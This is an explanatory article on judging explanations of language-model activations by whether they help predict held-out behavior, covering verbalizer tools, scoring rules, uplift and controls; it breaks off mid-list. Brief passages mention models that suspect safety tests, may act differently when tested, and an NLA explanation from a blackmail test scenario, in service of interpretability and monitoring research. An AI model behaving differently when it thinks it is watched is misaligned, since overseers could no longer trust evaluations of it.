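# Predicting held-out model behavior as a check on explanations of activations

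## What does it mean to check an explanation of activations by predicting behavior?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and compute their answers from them. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Since 2024, several groups have built tools that describe this in ordinary sentences, such as "the model suspects it is being tested" or "the model intends to refuse the request." These sentences can be fluent but false, and nobody can look up the model's real beliefs to check them. So researchers often judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do.

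A user might ask a model how to open an electronic lock without the key. Before the model replies, a researcher records its activations at the end of the prompt, and a tool turns them into two sentences: "The user wants to bypass an electronic lock. The model thinks this request is a test and will decline." The researcher, acting as the predictor, writes down "refusal" and then lets the model answer. The answer is held-out behavior because neither the tool nor the predictor has seen it. If the model refuses, the explanation has passed the check, though perhaps an easy one, since many people would have predicted the refusal from the request alone. A model that refuses every question about locks, without treating the request as a test, would also have refused.

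### How the tools get from numbers to sentences

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, with one part bringing in information from earlier tokens and another reworking what is already there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$, written $h_i^\ell$, is an activation, and the model it comes from is the target model. An activation late in a prompt contains traces of the text so far, the model's inferences from it, and some preparation for the words to come.

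The older way to read an activation is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as whether a sentence is true. They have to choose the property in advance and have labelled examples to train on. Tools that describe activations in sentences are meant to avoid both requirements.

The cheapest of them let the model read its own activation back. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe the procedure in four steps, with the word "CEO" as their example:

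1. Run the model on a text that contains the word, and save the activation at that token.
2. Transform the vector if necessary, for example to fit a different model.
3. Start the model on a second prompt, a list of strings each followed by a copy of itself, with a question mark as a stand-in at the end.
4. At a chosen layer, overwrite the question mark's activation with the saved one (this is called patching) and let the computation run on.

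The model then continues the pattern by writing what the vector seems to represent. A different second prompt draws out different information. For example, "Tell me facts about X" produces a description. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, the output referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and finally to Alexander.

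The second prompt cuts the activation off from its original text, so nothing more can leak in from there. But the layers after the patch go on computing, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that they can add information that the activation never held. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, met the same problem with a second prompt that asks the model to repeat or summarize a message, where the activation takes the place of the message. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have held the whole thought or only the name of the mountain, with the rest coming from the model's habit of finishing sentences. Their remedy is a relevancy score for each word $t_i$ of the output:

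$$P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i})$$

The score is the probability of the word with the activation $h$ in place, minus its probability without $h$. A word that is about as likely without $h$ scores near zero. In a test on text-based game worlds, where the model had to choose between two possible states of an object, the method recovered 60 to 80 percent of the information, about as much as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

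Patching gives the model a kind of input that was absent from its training, and the results can be poor. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tried it on a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with one averaged activation per scientific document. The outputs gave only a weak indication of the document's topic, and 100 of 500 collapsed into repetition. Averaging over a whole document is a harsh way to use the method, so this figure doesn't estimate how well patching works on single tokens.

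A verbalizer is a language model that takes activations as input and writes explanations of them. *LatentQA*, the paper that made the idea popular, trained one to answer open-ended questions. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model first writes a "control prompt" that plants a known attribute, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about the prompt. The researchers then give the control prompt to the target model and record its activations. The verbalizer learns to answer the questions correctly from those activations.

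Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this recipe. An activation oracle (AO) is a verbalizer for arbitrary questions. Its prompt names the layer, then has one placeholder token for each activation, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder the researchers add the activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$, scaled to the same length:

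$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The oracle's training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about system prompts, from the LatentQA work; yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true; and predicting the words just before or after the point where the activation was taken. The activations came from 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through the target model. In one demonstration, the researchers take activations from a model fine-tuned to play the game Taboo, in which it gives hints for a secret word but never states it, and ask the oracle for the word.

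Because an oracle is itself a capable language model, it can make inferences that the model it is explaining did not make. In a plain-language account of the same work, Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but hasn't combined them. An oracle trained to guess demographics might combine them itself and report that the model believes the user is Irish, when only the oracle has made that inference. At worst, the oracle confabulates, producing a plausible but unsupported guess.

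The natural language autoencoder (NLA) works without questions and without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair a verbalizer with a second model, the reconstructor. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the text and has to rebuild the activation from it. Call its attempt $R(z)$. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

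$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several texts for one activation, and training makes the ones that led to a smaller error more likely. To report progress the researchers compare the error with that of a lazy guess, the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

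This is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect copy. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after a first round of training on summaries written by another Claude model, and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training. The formula does not reward text for being true or readable. The texts stay in English because of the first round of training and a penalty for drifting away from it.

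A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also rebuilds activations, but it does so by combining a few active "features" from a very large, fixed dictionary, each with its own strength. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An SAE feature labelled "ends in 92" was active on the calculator's output, and one labelled "ends in 91" had been active since the model first read the question. Any account of what the model was "thinking" is an interpretation of these labels.

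### Three kinds of claim

The two sentences about the lock contain three claims. "The user wants to bypass an electronic lock" is an input claim, about the text the model has read. "The model thinks this request is a test" is a cognition claim, about what the model believes, intends or is computing. "Will decline" is a claim about what the model will output.

Real explanations can mix several kinds of claims, some true and some false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and used an NLA to explain the activation at the end of that line. The explanation describes a playful verse about an animal, which is an input claim and broadly right. It also mentions a header, "Foolish poetry!", and a request to fix a poem. These input claims are false, because the prompt contains neither. The explanation also offers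 several guesses at the next line, all about a rabbit. This is a claim about coming output, and the model did go on to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The explanation doesn't state that the model has a plan. The researchers inferred the plan from the guesses, then tested it by intervening on the activation. So a cognition claim may come from the reader of an explanation. In other cases the explanation states it explicitly, as when an NLA explanation from a safety test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

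Anyone who has the prompt can check an input claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in bulk, using a smaller Claude model to extract the claims from each explanation and compare them with the text. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about details. For example, an NLA given a passage on Korean royal history would name the right dynasty but also name a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat through training.

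A claim about the model's cognition can't be checked against a text, as a claim about its input can. The researchers state that the model's true belief is unobservable. A tool's record on input claims also doesn't establish whether its cognition claims are accurate. One could argue that a tool that reports a nonexistent header will also report a nonexistent suspicion, or that a tool that gets themes right will also get the theme of a suspicion right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rightly limit their error analysis to claims about the input, because it contains no case in which anyone knew what the model believed.

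Behavior is attractive as a test because a claim about what a model will output is easy to check by running the model. A claim about the model's cognition can have consequences for its output, but predicting them takes an extra assumption. For example, "the model thinks this is a test" leads to "it will refuse" only if we also assume something about how this model behaves in tests. If the model relaxed its rules in tests because nothing real was at stake, the same belief would lead to the opposite prediction.

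### Simulatability

The idea of judging explanations by prediction is older than the tools. A model is simulatable if a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests of this in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model will do on an edited version of the input.

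Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested the proposal in a controlled experiment. They used two small classifiers, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Thirty-two students predicted the classifiers' outputs before seeing explanations and again afterward, on the same items, so that any gain in the second round came from the explanations. In the forward test, the explained examples were different from the items to predict. Earlier studies had often used the same items for both, in which case an explanation that shows the model's predicted probability reveals the answer. The researchers also balanced the items so that nobody could do well by guessing the correct label instead of the model's output.

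Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped in any test. LIME, which lists the input features that matter most near one example, raised students' accuracy on the census data by about 11 points, from a baseline near 71 percent. A method that shows the most similar known case raised their accuracy on edited inputs by about 10 points, from 63 percent. These were the only significant results among twenty comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one, so even these two deserve some caution. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

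*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the counterfactual test to language models that explain their own answers in words. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers had language models write such follow-up questions and asked people what answer the explanation implied. They measured precision, the share of follow-up questions on which the reader's inference matched the model's answer, and generality, the variety of questions to which the explanation applies. In one mismatch, GPT-4 said that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then said that pork belly is not hard to find there.

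On yes-or-no questions, precision was between 77 and 84 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. It fell to 38 percent when the researchers made the model argue for the answer it had rejected, so precision can be used to distinguish bad explanations from better ones. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02). This is the most useful result of the older work for anyone reading an NLA's fluent paragraphs, because it means a convincing explanation is no more likely to predict behavior than an unconvincing one.

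Chen and colleagues ran the test only with explanations, so they could not tell how well people would have guessed without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) restores that comparison by testing human users and language-model judges before and after they see the explanations.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that automates the whole procedure. An explainer attaches an explanation to each of a set of questions that the target model has already answered. The predictor, GPT-4, reads the ten questions most similar to a new one, with their answers and explanations, and estimates the probability that the target model will answer "yes" to the new question. It never sees an explanation for the new question. The questions cover twelve safety-related topics, such as power seeking and harmful requests. They have no correct answers, because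 an explanation that only taught calculus, for example, would help predict a competent model's answers to calculus questions without describing the model's internals. The test questions also use phrases that are absent from the examples, so that the predictor cannot succeed by interpolation alone.

No explanation method improved GPT-4's predictions on average. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast and the model's actual probabilities, so lower is better. For one target model, GPT-4 scored 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it scored 0.08 without them and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. Ten human predictors, tested on a sample of the questions, also showed no overall gain from explanations. To check whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues tested it on an artificial model whose workings they knew. A rough but true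 description cut the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16.

The target models were small models from 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and none of the four methods was a verbalizer, so we can't judge activation oracles or NLAs by this result. The reasoning behind the benchmark still applies. A fully faithful and complete explanation would allow accurate forecasts, so allowing useful forecasts is a necessary condition for being both, but not a sufficient one. A true explanation of one small part of a computation may not help with forecasting, and an explanation can help for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

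Explanations of activations can give away the behavior to be predicted, a problem that Hase and Bansal had designed their test to avoid. An explanation such as "will decline" does this much as LIME's predicted probability does. At the last token of a prompt, the target model is already preparing its first word, so a tool that reads out that preparation will predict the refusal without finding any reason for it. Counterfactual versions of the test, which researchers applied to verbalizers in 2026, are partly meant to avoid this problem.

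### Predicting activations is a different test

Explanations can also be checked by predicting activations, which is easy to confuse with predicting behavior. For example, one can score the feature label "ends in 92" by asking a reader to predict from it which tokens the feature will be active on. Training an NLA similarly involves a reconstructor that predicts a whole activation from its explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also test single claims by deleting one from an explanation and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. Deleting true claims worsens the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern is noisy, and the check is weak on a single transcript.

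All of these score a text against an activation without requiring a forecast of behavior. A text can do well on these tests and still be bad for predicting behavior, or the reverse. In early NLA runs that skipped the training on summaries, some texts degenerated into garble while the fraction of variance explained kept rising. Those texts helped the reconstructor but would have been useless to a human predictor. A verbatim copy of the prompt should also allow good reconstruction, though it makes no claim about the model's cognition. Conversely, "it will decline" may forecast the next reply perfectly but describe very little of what is in the activation.

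The same researchers ran five evaluations on their explanations during training to see whether the texts became more informative about the target model, as well as easier to reconstruct activations from. Scores rose on all five, though sometimes only slightly (from 83 to 86 percent on a classification task). They add that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five. The scores can therefore be used to compare NLAs, but they don't show whether any NLA works better than reading the prompt.

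## How is the test run and scored?

Researchers test whether an explanation adds anything to the prompt by comparing two predictions of the same behavior, one made from the prompt alone and one made from the prompt and the explanation. The comparison is easy to spoil, usually by letting the explanation reveal the outcome.

### From a cut point to a behavior rate

The researcher first chooses a cut point, the place in the text where the predictor stops reading and the held-out behavior begins. In the lock example, this is the end of the user's question. For a model that reasons at length before answering, the cut point can fall anywhere in the reasoning. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) cut the responses of four reasoning models at the end of every sentence and measured what each model would do from there.

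The tool may read activations only at or before the cut. In these models, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so an activation from the prompt isn't affected by words the model chooses later. An activation from five words into "I'm sorry, but I can't help" is already affected by "I'm sorry, but I can't", so a tool that reports a refusal there is describing text the model has already written.

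A tool's success at detecting a behavior in finished transcripts is weak evidence that it can forecast that behavior. Kortukov and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from every sentence of a response to predict what the model would ultimately do. They trained a second probe of the same kind only on activations from the final answers, where the behavior is already in the text. The second probe was much worse at forecasting on all the datasets, though the gap narrowed toward the end of the reasoning.

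Next, the researcher fixes the explanation and the choice of layer, token and question before anyone sees the outcome. Otherwise, someone who knows that the model refused could look through explanations of twenty tokens and pick the one that mentions refusing. The definition of the behavior must also be fixed. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use behavior on edited prompts as the outcome. They write a yes-or-no question when they first notice a behavior and apply it unchanged to every later response. A separate model describes each edit without seeing its effect, so the wording can't reveal the answer. Their predictor chooses which tokens to inspect, or what to ask an activation oracle, after reading the claim it has to judge, so the explanation isn't fixed in advance, but the predictor still chooses without seeing the outcome.

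The predictor has to turn an explanation such as "the model thinks this is a test" into a forecast that can be wrong, such as "the reply will be a refusal, with probability 0.9". Karvonen and colleagues use a fixed form for this, which names the behavior, its current rate and the edit. The predictor then gives the probability that the edit will change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. Turning an explanation into a forecast relies on assumptions about how beliefs lead to actions, so a bad forecast can come from a false explanation or from a poor inference from a true one.

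Finally, the researcher runs the model. One run is rarely enough because language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so a model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. When Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt, between 23 and 88 percent of the prompts, depending on the model and dataset, produced more than one behavior. Researchers therefore sample many continuations from the cut point and record the behavior rate $r$, the share of continuations that show the behavior.

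The rate is itself an estimate. With $n$ continuations its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

which for a true rate of one half is about 16 percentage points with ten continuations and 9 with thirty. In one example from Kortukov and colleagues, a response that began "Okay, so I need to" led to compliance 70 percent of the time, and one that began "Alright, so I need to" only 40 percent of the time. With ten continuations behind each figure, that gap could be chance. Karvonen and colleagues use thirty responses and also leave a margin. They label a claim true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved the rate by at most 15, and discard everything in between. This gives clean labels, but it removes moderate effects, which may be the hardest to forecast.

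### Scoring the forecasts

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the predictor gives the behavior that occurs a probability above 50 percent. This measure is simple, but it is easy to inflate. If a model refuses 95 percent of the requests in a dataset, a predictor that always answers "refusal" is 95 percent accurate.

AUROC is the chance that a random case with the behavior gets a higher forecast than a random case without it. The predictor that always answers "refusal" with the same confidence scores only 0.5. But AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. A predictor that gives refusal a probability of 0.51 whenever the model refuses and 0.49 whenever it complies has perfect accuracy and a perfect AUROC, although both probabilities are close to even odds.

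Log loss takes the stated probability into account. If the predictor gave probability $q$ to what happened, its loss is $-\log_2 q$, measured in bits. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 1 bit, and 0.51 costs 0.97 bits. When the outcome is a behavior rate $r$ and the forecast is $q$, the average loss over the continuations is

$$L(q) = -r\log_2 q - (1-r)\log_2(1-q) = H(r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\Vert\,q)$$

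The entropy $H(r)$ comes from the model's randomness, so no forecast can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and it is zero only when $q = r$. A predictor therefore gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

Absolute error on a single outcome is not a proper score. Suppose a model refuses 70 percent of the time. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected error of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, but a forecast of 1 has an expected error of only 0.30. An explanation that merely made the predictor overconfident would therefore look useful. Kortukov and colleagues use absolute error but compare the forecast with a rate over many continuations, which largely removes the incentive to exaggerate. The divergence that Mills and colleagues use is proper, and they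 also report the average absolute gap between forecast and actual probability because it is easier to interpret.

The weakness of log loss is that it penalizes confident mistakes severely. Giving a probability of 0.001 to something that then happens adds about 10 bits to the loss, and giving it a probability of zero makes the loss infinite, so one case can dominate the score in a small experiment. A common remedy is to keep forecasts within limits such as 0.01 and 0.99. Log loss is worth reporting together with AUROC because each can reveal problems that the other hides. Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC, so a tool that made their predictor overconfident without changing how it ranked the claims would not change their AUROC.

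### Uplift

Let $x$ be the text up to the cut point and $E$ the explanation. Uplift is the improvement in the predictor's score when it gets $E$ in addition to $x$. In terms of loss, where lower is better,

$$\text{uplift} = L(x) - L(x, E)$$

For accuracy and AUROC, the order of subtraction is reversed. Both scores should come from the same predictor on the same cases, so that the difficulty of a case affects both and mostly cancels out.

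Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure uplift in accuracy for models that explain their own answers in words. They asked 18 models to classify cases from tables of data, for example whether a patient has heart disease. Five predictor models then forecast each model's answer on a similar case, with and without its explanation of the original one. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A predictor that is already right 90 percent of the time can gain at most 10 points, so the researchers also divide the gain by the room that was left:

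$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

This normalized simulatability gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* notes that an uplift near zero may only reflect a high baseline, while a negative uplift indicates that explanations sometimes mislead.

The denominator of the NSG assumes that perfect prediction is possible, but it isn't when a model sometimes answers at random. Mayne and colleagues estimated the real limit for two models by computing the score of an ideal predictor that knows each model's most likely answer to every question. For Qwen3-32B, the limit was an NSG of 78 percent, and the explanations reached 36 percent, a little under half of the limit.

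Without such a limit, scores from different datasets are hard to compare. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example using small models trained to pool the results of several scientific studies. A probe predicted the studies' total precision from the models' activations. The share of variance it could predict fell from 0.64 on the original data to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The best possible prediction from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while prediction from simple inputs alone rose from 0.01 to 0.09. Measured between these floors and ceilings, the probe recovered 78 percent of the available range on the old data and 82 percent on the new, so its lower score didn't show that the models had become worse at representing the quantity. Likewise, a lower uplift on one set of prompts may mean only that there was less to predict.

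### Why not score the explanation alone?

If the predictor is given the explanation without the text, the explanation can score well by repeating the prompt or stating the outcome. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a score designed to control for the second problem, where the explanation directly leaks the model's output.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the explanations contained some information about behavior but added almost nothing to a forecast made from the transcript alone. A language-model judge searched the output of a natural language autoencoder for hints that an edit would change the model's behavior, without knowing whether it did. The judge found at least one hint for 47 percent of the edits that changed the behavior and 30 percent of those that did not. The frequency of hints predicted the result with an AUROC of 0.60. The predictor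 that read only the transcript scored 0.77, and adding the hints to its forecast changed that score by 0.001.

The opposite error is also possible, because an explanation can do badly alone and still be useful. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open. Most words are unambiguous, so this representation would score worse than the baseline, the words themselves, and subtracting the baseline's score from its score would give a negative result, even though it supplies the information the words lack. The paper instead gives the probe the baseline and the representation together, then subtracts the score of the baseline alone. With the second contextual layer of ELMo, an older language model, this raised the measured part-of-speech information from 0.16 to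 0.20 bits. Uplift follows the same design, with the transcript as the baseline.

### Why a perfect explanation can add no information

Suppose we hold the weights of the target model and the verbalizer fixed. The text $x$ then completely determines the activation $h(x)$. The verbalizer writes $E$ from this activation, perhaps with some random choices of words, $\varepsilon_E$. The target model produces its behavior $B$ from the same text, with random choices of its own, $\varepsilon_B$:

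$$E = g(h(x), \varepsilon_E), \qquad B = b(x, \varepsilon_B)$$

The two sets of random choices are independent of each other. Once we know $x$, learning $E$ therefore cannot change the probability of $B$:

$$P(B \mid x, E) = P(B \mid x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(B; E \mid x) = 0$$

The last expression is Shannon's conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which $E$ reduces an ideal reader's uncertainty about $B$ when they already have $x$. It is zero for every explanation, even a true and complete one. Garg relies on the corresponding limit for probes, that no representation allows better prediction than the full input does.

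The argument holds only if $x$ is everything the model has read up to the cut. If the predictor isn't shown a hidden system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), an explanation can help just by revealing the prompt's contents. The argument also fails if the tool reads activations from after the cut, because $E$ then depends on the random choices that produced $B$. The rule about cut points is meant to prevent this leak.

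Uplift can still be real, because actual predictors are not ideal readers, and most of them don't know the weights. For example, two models might react differently to the same request because one has learned to refuse whenever it suspects a test. If a reader doesn't know which model is in use, an explanation that mentions the suspicion is evidence about the weights, and therefore about the reply. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $I(B;E\mid x,\theta)$ is zero but $I(B;E\mid x)$ may not be.

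Other predictors have the weights but cannot run them. The weights determine the model's behavior, but nobody can work out a reply by inspecting billions of numbers. A predictor that can run the model needs no explanation, since it can measure the rate directly from thirty samples. Karvonen and colleagues therefore let their predictor read activations but forbid it to edit the prompt or intervene in the computation. They concede that predicting results one could measure has no use in itself, but defend the test as a proxy for questions that no clean experiment can settle, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested caused a behavior.

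### Information that a particular reader can use

Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with intercepted messages in code. The coded messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones by Shannon's measure, because unlimited computation would break the code, but they contain almost no information for anyone who can't break it.

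Their alternative begins with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of forecasting rules that a given reader is able to use. A rule $f$ takes in the text and gives a probability for each behavior. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average log loss of the best rule in the set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid x) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](B)\big]$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this becomes Shannon's conditional entropy. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information, as decoding a message does. *Data Checklist (2024)* applies this to features computed from a dataset, which add no information but can make the existing information easier to use. An explanation of an activation can help in the same way, by giving the reader the result of a computation they couldn't do themselves.

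Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to readers who already have a baseline. With the transcript as baseline, the information that the explanation adds is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(E \to B \mid x) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid x) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid x, E)$$

This is uplift in log loss for the best reader in $\mathcal{V}$. It can't be negative, because the definition lets that reader ignore $E$. An actual predictor may be unable to ignore a confident but false explanation, so measured uplift can be negative.

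Uplift depends on the predictor as well as on the explanation. A very weak predictor may be unable to work out what an explanation implies, and an unlimited one that knew the weights would gain nothing from it, so any benefit lies between these extremes. Karvonen and colleagues saw part of this pattern with models they had trained to explain their own behavior in words. They gave the explanations to five predictors, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The weaker predictors improved, while the strongest got worse. The explanations made specific claims that were often wrong, so redundancy alone does not account for this result. A report of uplift should therefore name the predictor and include results for several. A tool that helps one year's predictors may also stop helping the next year's, even if the tool doesn't change.

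### Two controls

Positive uplift doesn't show that the activations supplied anything the text lacked. A verbalizer that can recover the prompt from the activations can draw conclusions from it, as any reader could, and pass them to the predictor. To check for this, one can have a model that has read only the text write a commentary of the same length and style, then give the predictor that commentary instead of the explanation.

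The numbers below are invented. The model refused the request about the lock, and each row gives the probability the predictor had assigned to a refusal.

| The predictor reads | Probability of refusal | Loss (bits) | Gain over transcript (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.80 | 0.322 | – |
| Transcript and another prompt's explanation | 0.81 | 0.304 | 0.018 |
| Transcript and commentary | 0.88 | 0.184 | 0.138 |
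| Transcript and explanation | 0.90 | 0.152 | 0.170 |

The explanation has an uplift of 0.170 bits, but the commentary achieves 0.138 bits without access to activations. Only the remaining 0.032 bits, about a fifth of the uplift, can be credited to the activations. A single case is not enough to establish a result, which requires an average over many prompts. *Mecha-nudges for Machines (2026)* defines usable information for individual cases and notes that it can be negative. For instance, if the explanation had lowered the probability of refusal to 0.70, the loss would have been 0.515 bits and the uplift −0.193.

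The writer of the commentary should be as capable as the verbalizer, and ideally the same underlying model. Otherwise the remainder partly measures which model writes better commentaries. The explanation and the commentary may also each contain something the other lacks, which subtracting their separate scores would hide. This problem follows from Hewitt and colleagues' argument about baselines. It is better to add a condition in which the predictor reads both. If the probability then rose to 0.93, the loss would be 0.105 bits, and the explanation would have added about 0.08 bits to the commentary instead of 0.032.

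Mayne and colleagues ran a similar control on models' written self-explanations. They replaced each one with an explanation by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models. A model with no access to the target's internals could therefore provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The researchers emphasize the remainder, which was positive in all five families, and take it as evidence of self-knowledge. Both readings fit the data, but without the swap, the whole gain would have been attributed to self-knowledge.

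Such a remainder is only loosely related to privileged information. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) use that term in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* for what one can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. A forecast of the next reply never meets this definition, because anyone who can prompt the model can sample the reply. Their baselines work from the input text, or from text reconstructed from the activations, and test whether a verbalizer's answers require the target model's internals.

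The other control, in the second row of the table, replaces the explanation with one that the same tool wrote for a different prompt. Any explanation might help a little, by making the predictor spend longer on its prediction or by giving it general facts, such as that the model often refuses. The swap keeps these gains but should remove any gain that depends on what the model computed for the original prompt.

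The result depends on which other prompt the mismatched explanation comes from. An explanation about a cake recipe is obviously wrong for a question about locks, so the predictor may ignore it or make worse predictions because of it. Worse predictions lower the score for the mismatched explanation, which makes the correct one look better than it should. A similar prompt, such as another request about locks that the model accepted, makes the test harder. If the explanation from that request helps just as much, the predictor is responding to the topic and not to anything specific about how the model interpreted the original request.

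## How can an explanation that only restates the prompt pass the test?

The tool in the lock example might have produced only "The user wants to open an electronic lock without the key." A predictor who saw just this sentence would probably forecast a refusal, and would probably be right. But the sentence only repeats the prompt and makes no claim about the model's cognition, so the predictor would be inferring the refusal from general knowledge of chatbots and locks.

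An explanation that only repeats the prompt tells a predictor who already has the prompt nothing new, so it should not beat the transcript-only baseline. But a verbalizer is a language model, so once it has recovered the topic from the activation, it can add knowledge of its own ("requests to defeat locks raise safety concerns") or guess how the text will continue ("an apology is likely to follow"). Either addition could improve a forecast, even for a predictor who has the prompt. The verbalizer could make these additions whether or not the target model represented a concern or was preparing an apology.

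Swapping in another prompt's explanation doesn't expose these cases, because a summary of the lock question also fits the lock question better than it fits a cake recipe. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) illustrates how an explanation can match the right activation and still be a poor guide to what is true of it. The paper tested whether a monitor model could use NLA explanations to pick out the true account of an activation. Across 40 conversations, the monitor picked the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent account with one, two or four false claims, it picked the true one only 56 to 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

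### Benchmarks that the text alone can solve

Some benchmarks test verbalizers on facts instead of forecasts, but the same problem arises and is easier to study. In a task called feature extraction, the target model reads a text about a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer must use the activations to name a related fact, such as the currency. Li and colleagues checked whether the task requires activations by giving an ordinary copy of the same model the question and the original text, but no activations.

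On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the text-only model and a verbalizer trained by the LatentQA recipe both averaged 0.64 over six kinds of fact, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, a model of the same size, the figures were 0.68, 0.61 and 0.27, in the same order. Patchscopes came last even though the scoring favored it, since it produced one output for every layer of the verbalizer and only one had to be correct.

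With Llama 3, the LatentQA verbalizer beat the text-only model on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and playing positions (0.66 against 0.59), but it lost on the countries that dishes come from (0.45 against 0.58). Its scores are averages over activations from fifteen layers, so a single layer might score much higher. The researchers also report layer 15 separately, but its average is only 0.61.

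A tie leaves open whether the verbalizer used the target's computations. Llama 3 may well represent "dollar" when it processes text about the United States, and the verbalizer may have decoded that. But the score would be the same if the activations contained only "United States" and the verbalizer supplied the currency itself. Li and colleagues conclude that such a benchmark can show whether information about the input gets lost inside the target model, but not whether the target adds anything.

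For the verbalizer to answer from its own knowledge, the activations must preserve enough of the text. Li and colleagues tested this by inversion, which means rebuilding the prompt from the activations:

1. Train a model, the inverter, to write out a passage from the activations that the passage produced at layer 15. The training set had 8.8 million web passages.
2. Run the inverter on activations from the feature-extraction task, which was not part of its training. The result is an imperfect copy of each prompt.
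3. Give the copy and the question to an ordinary Llama 3, which never sees an activation.

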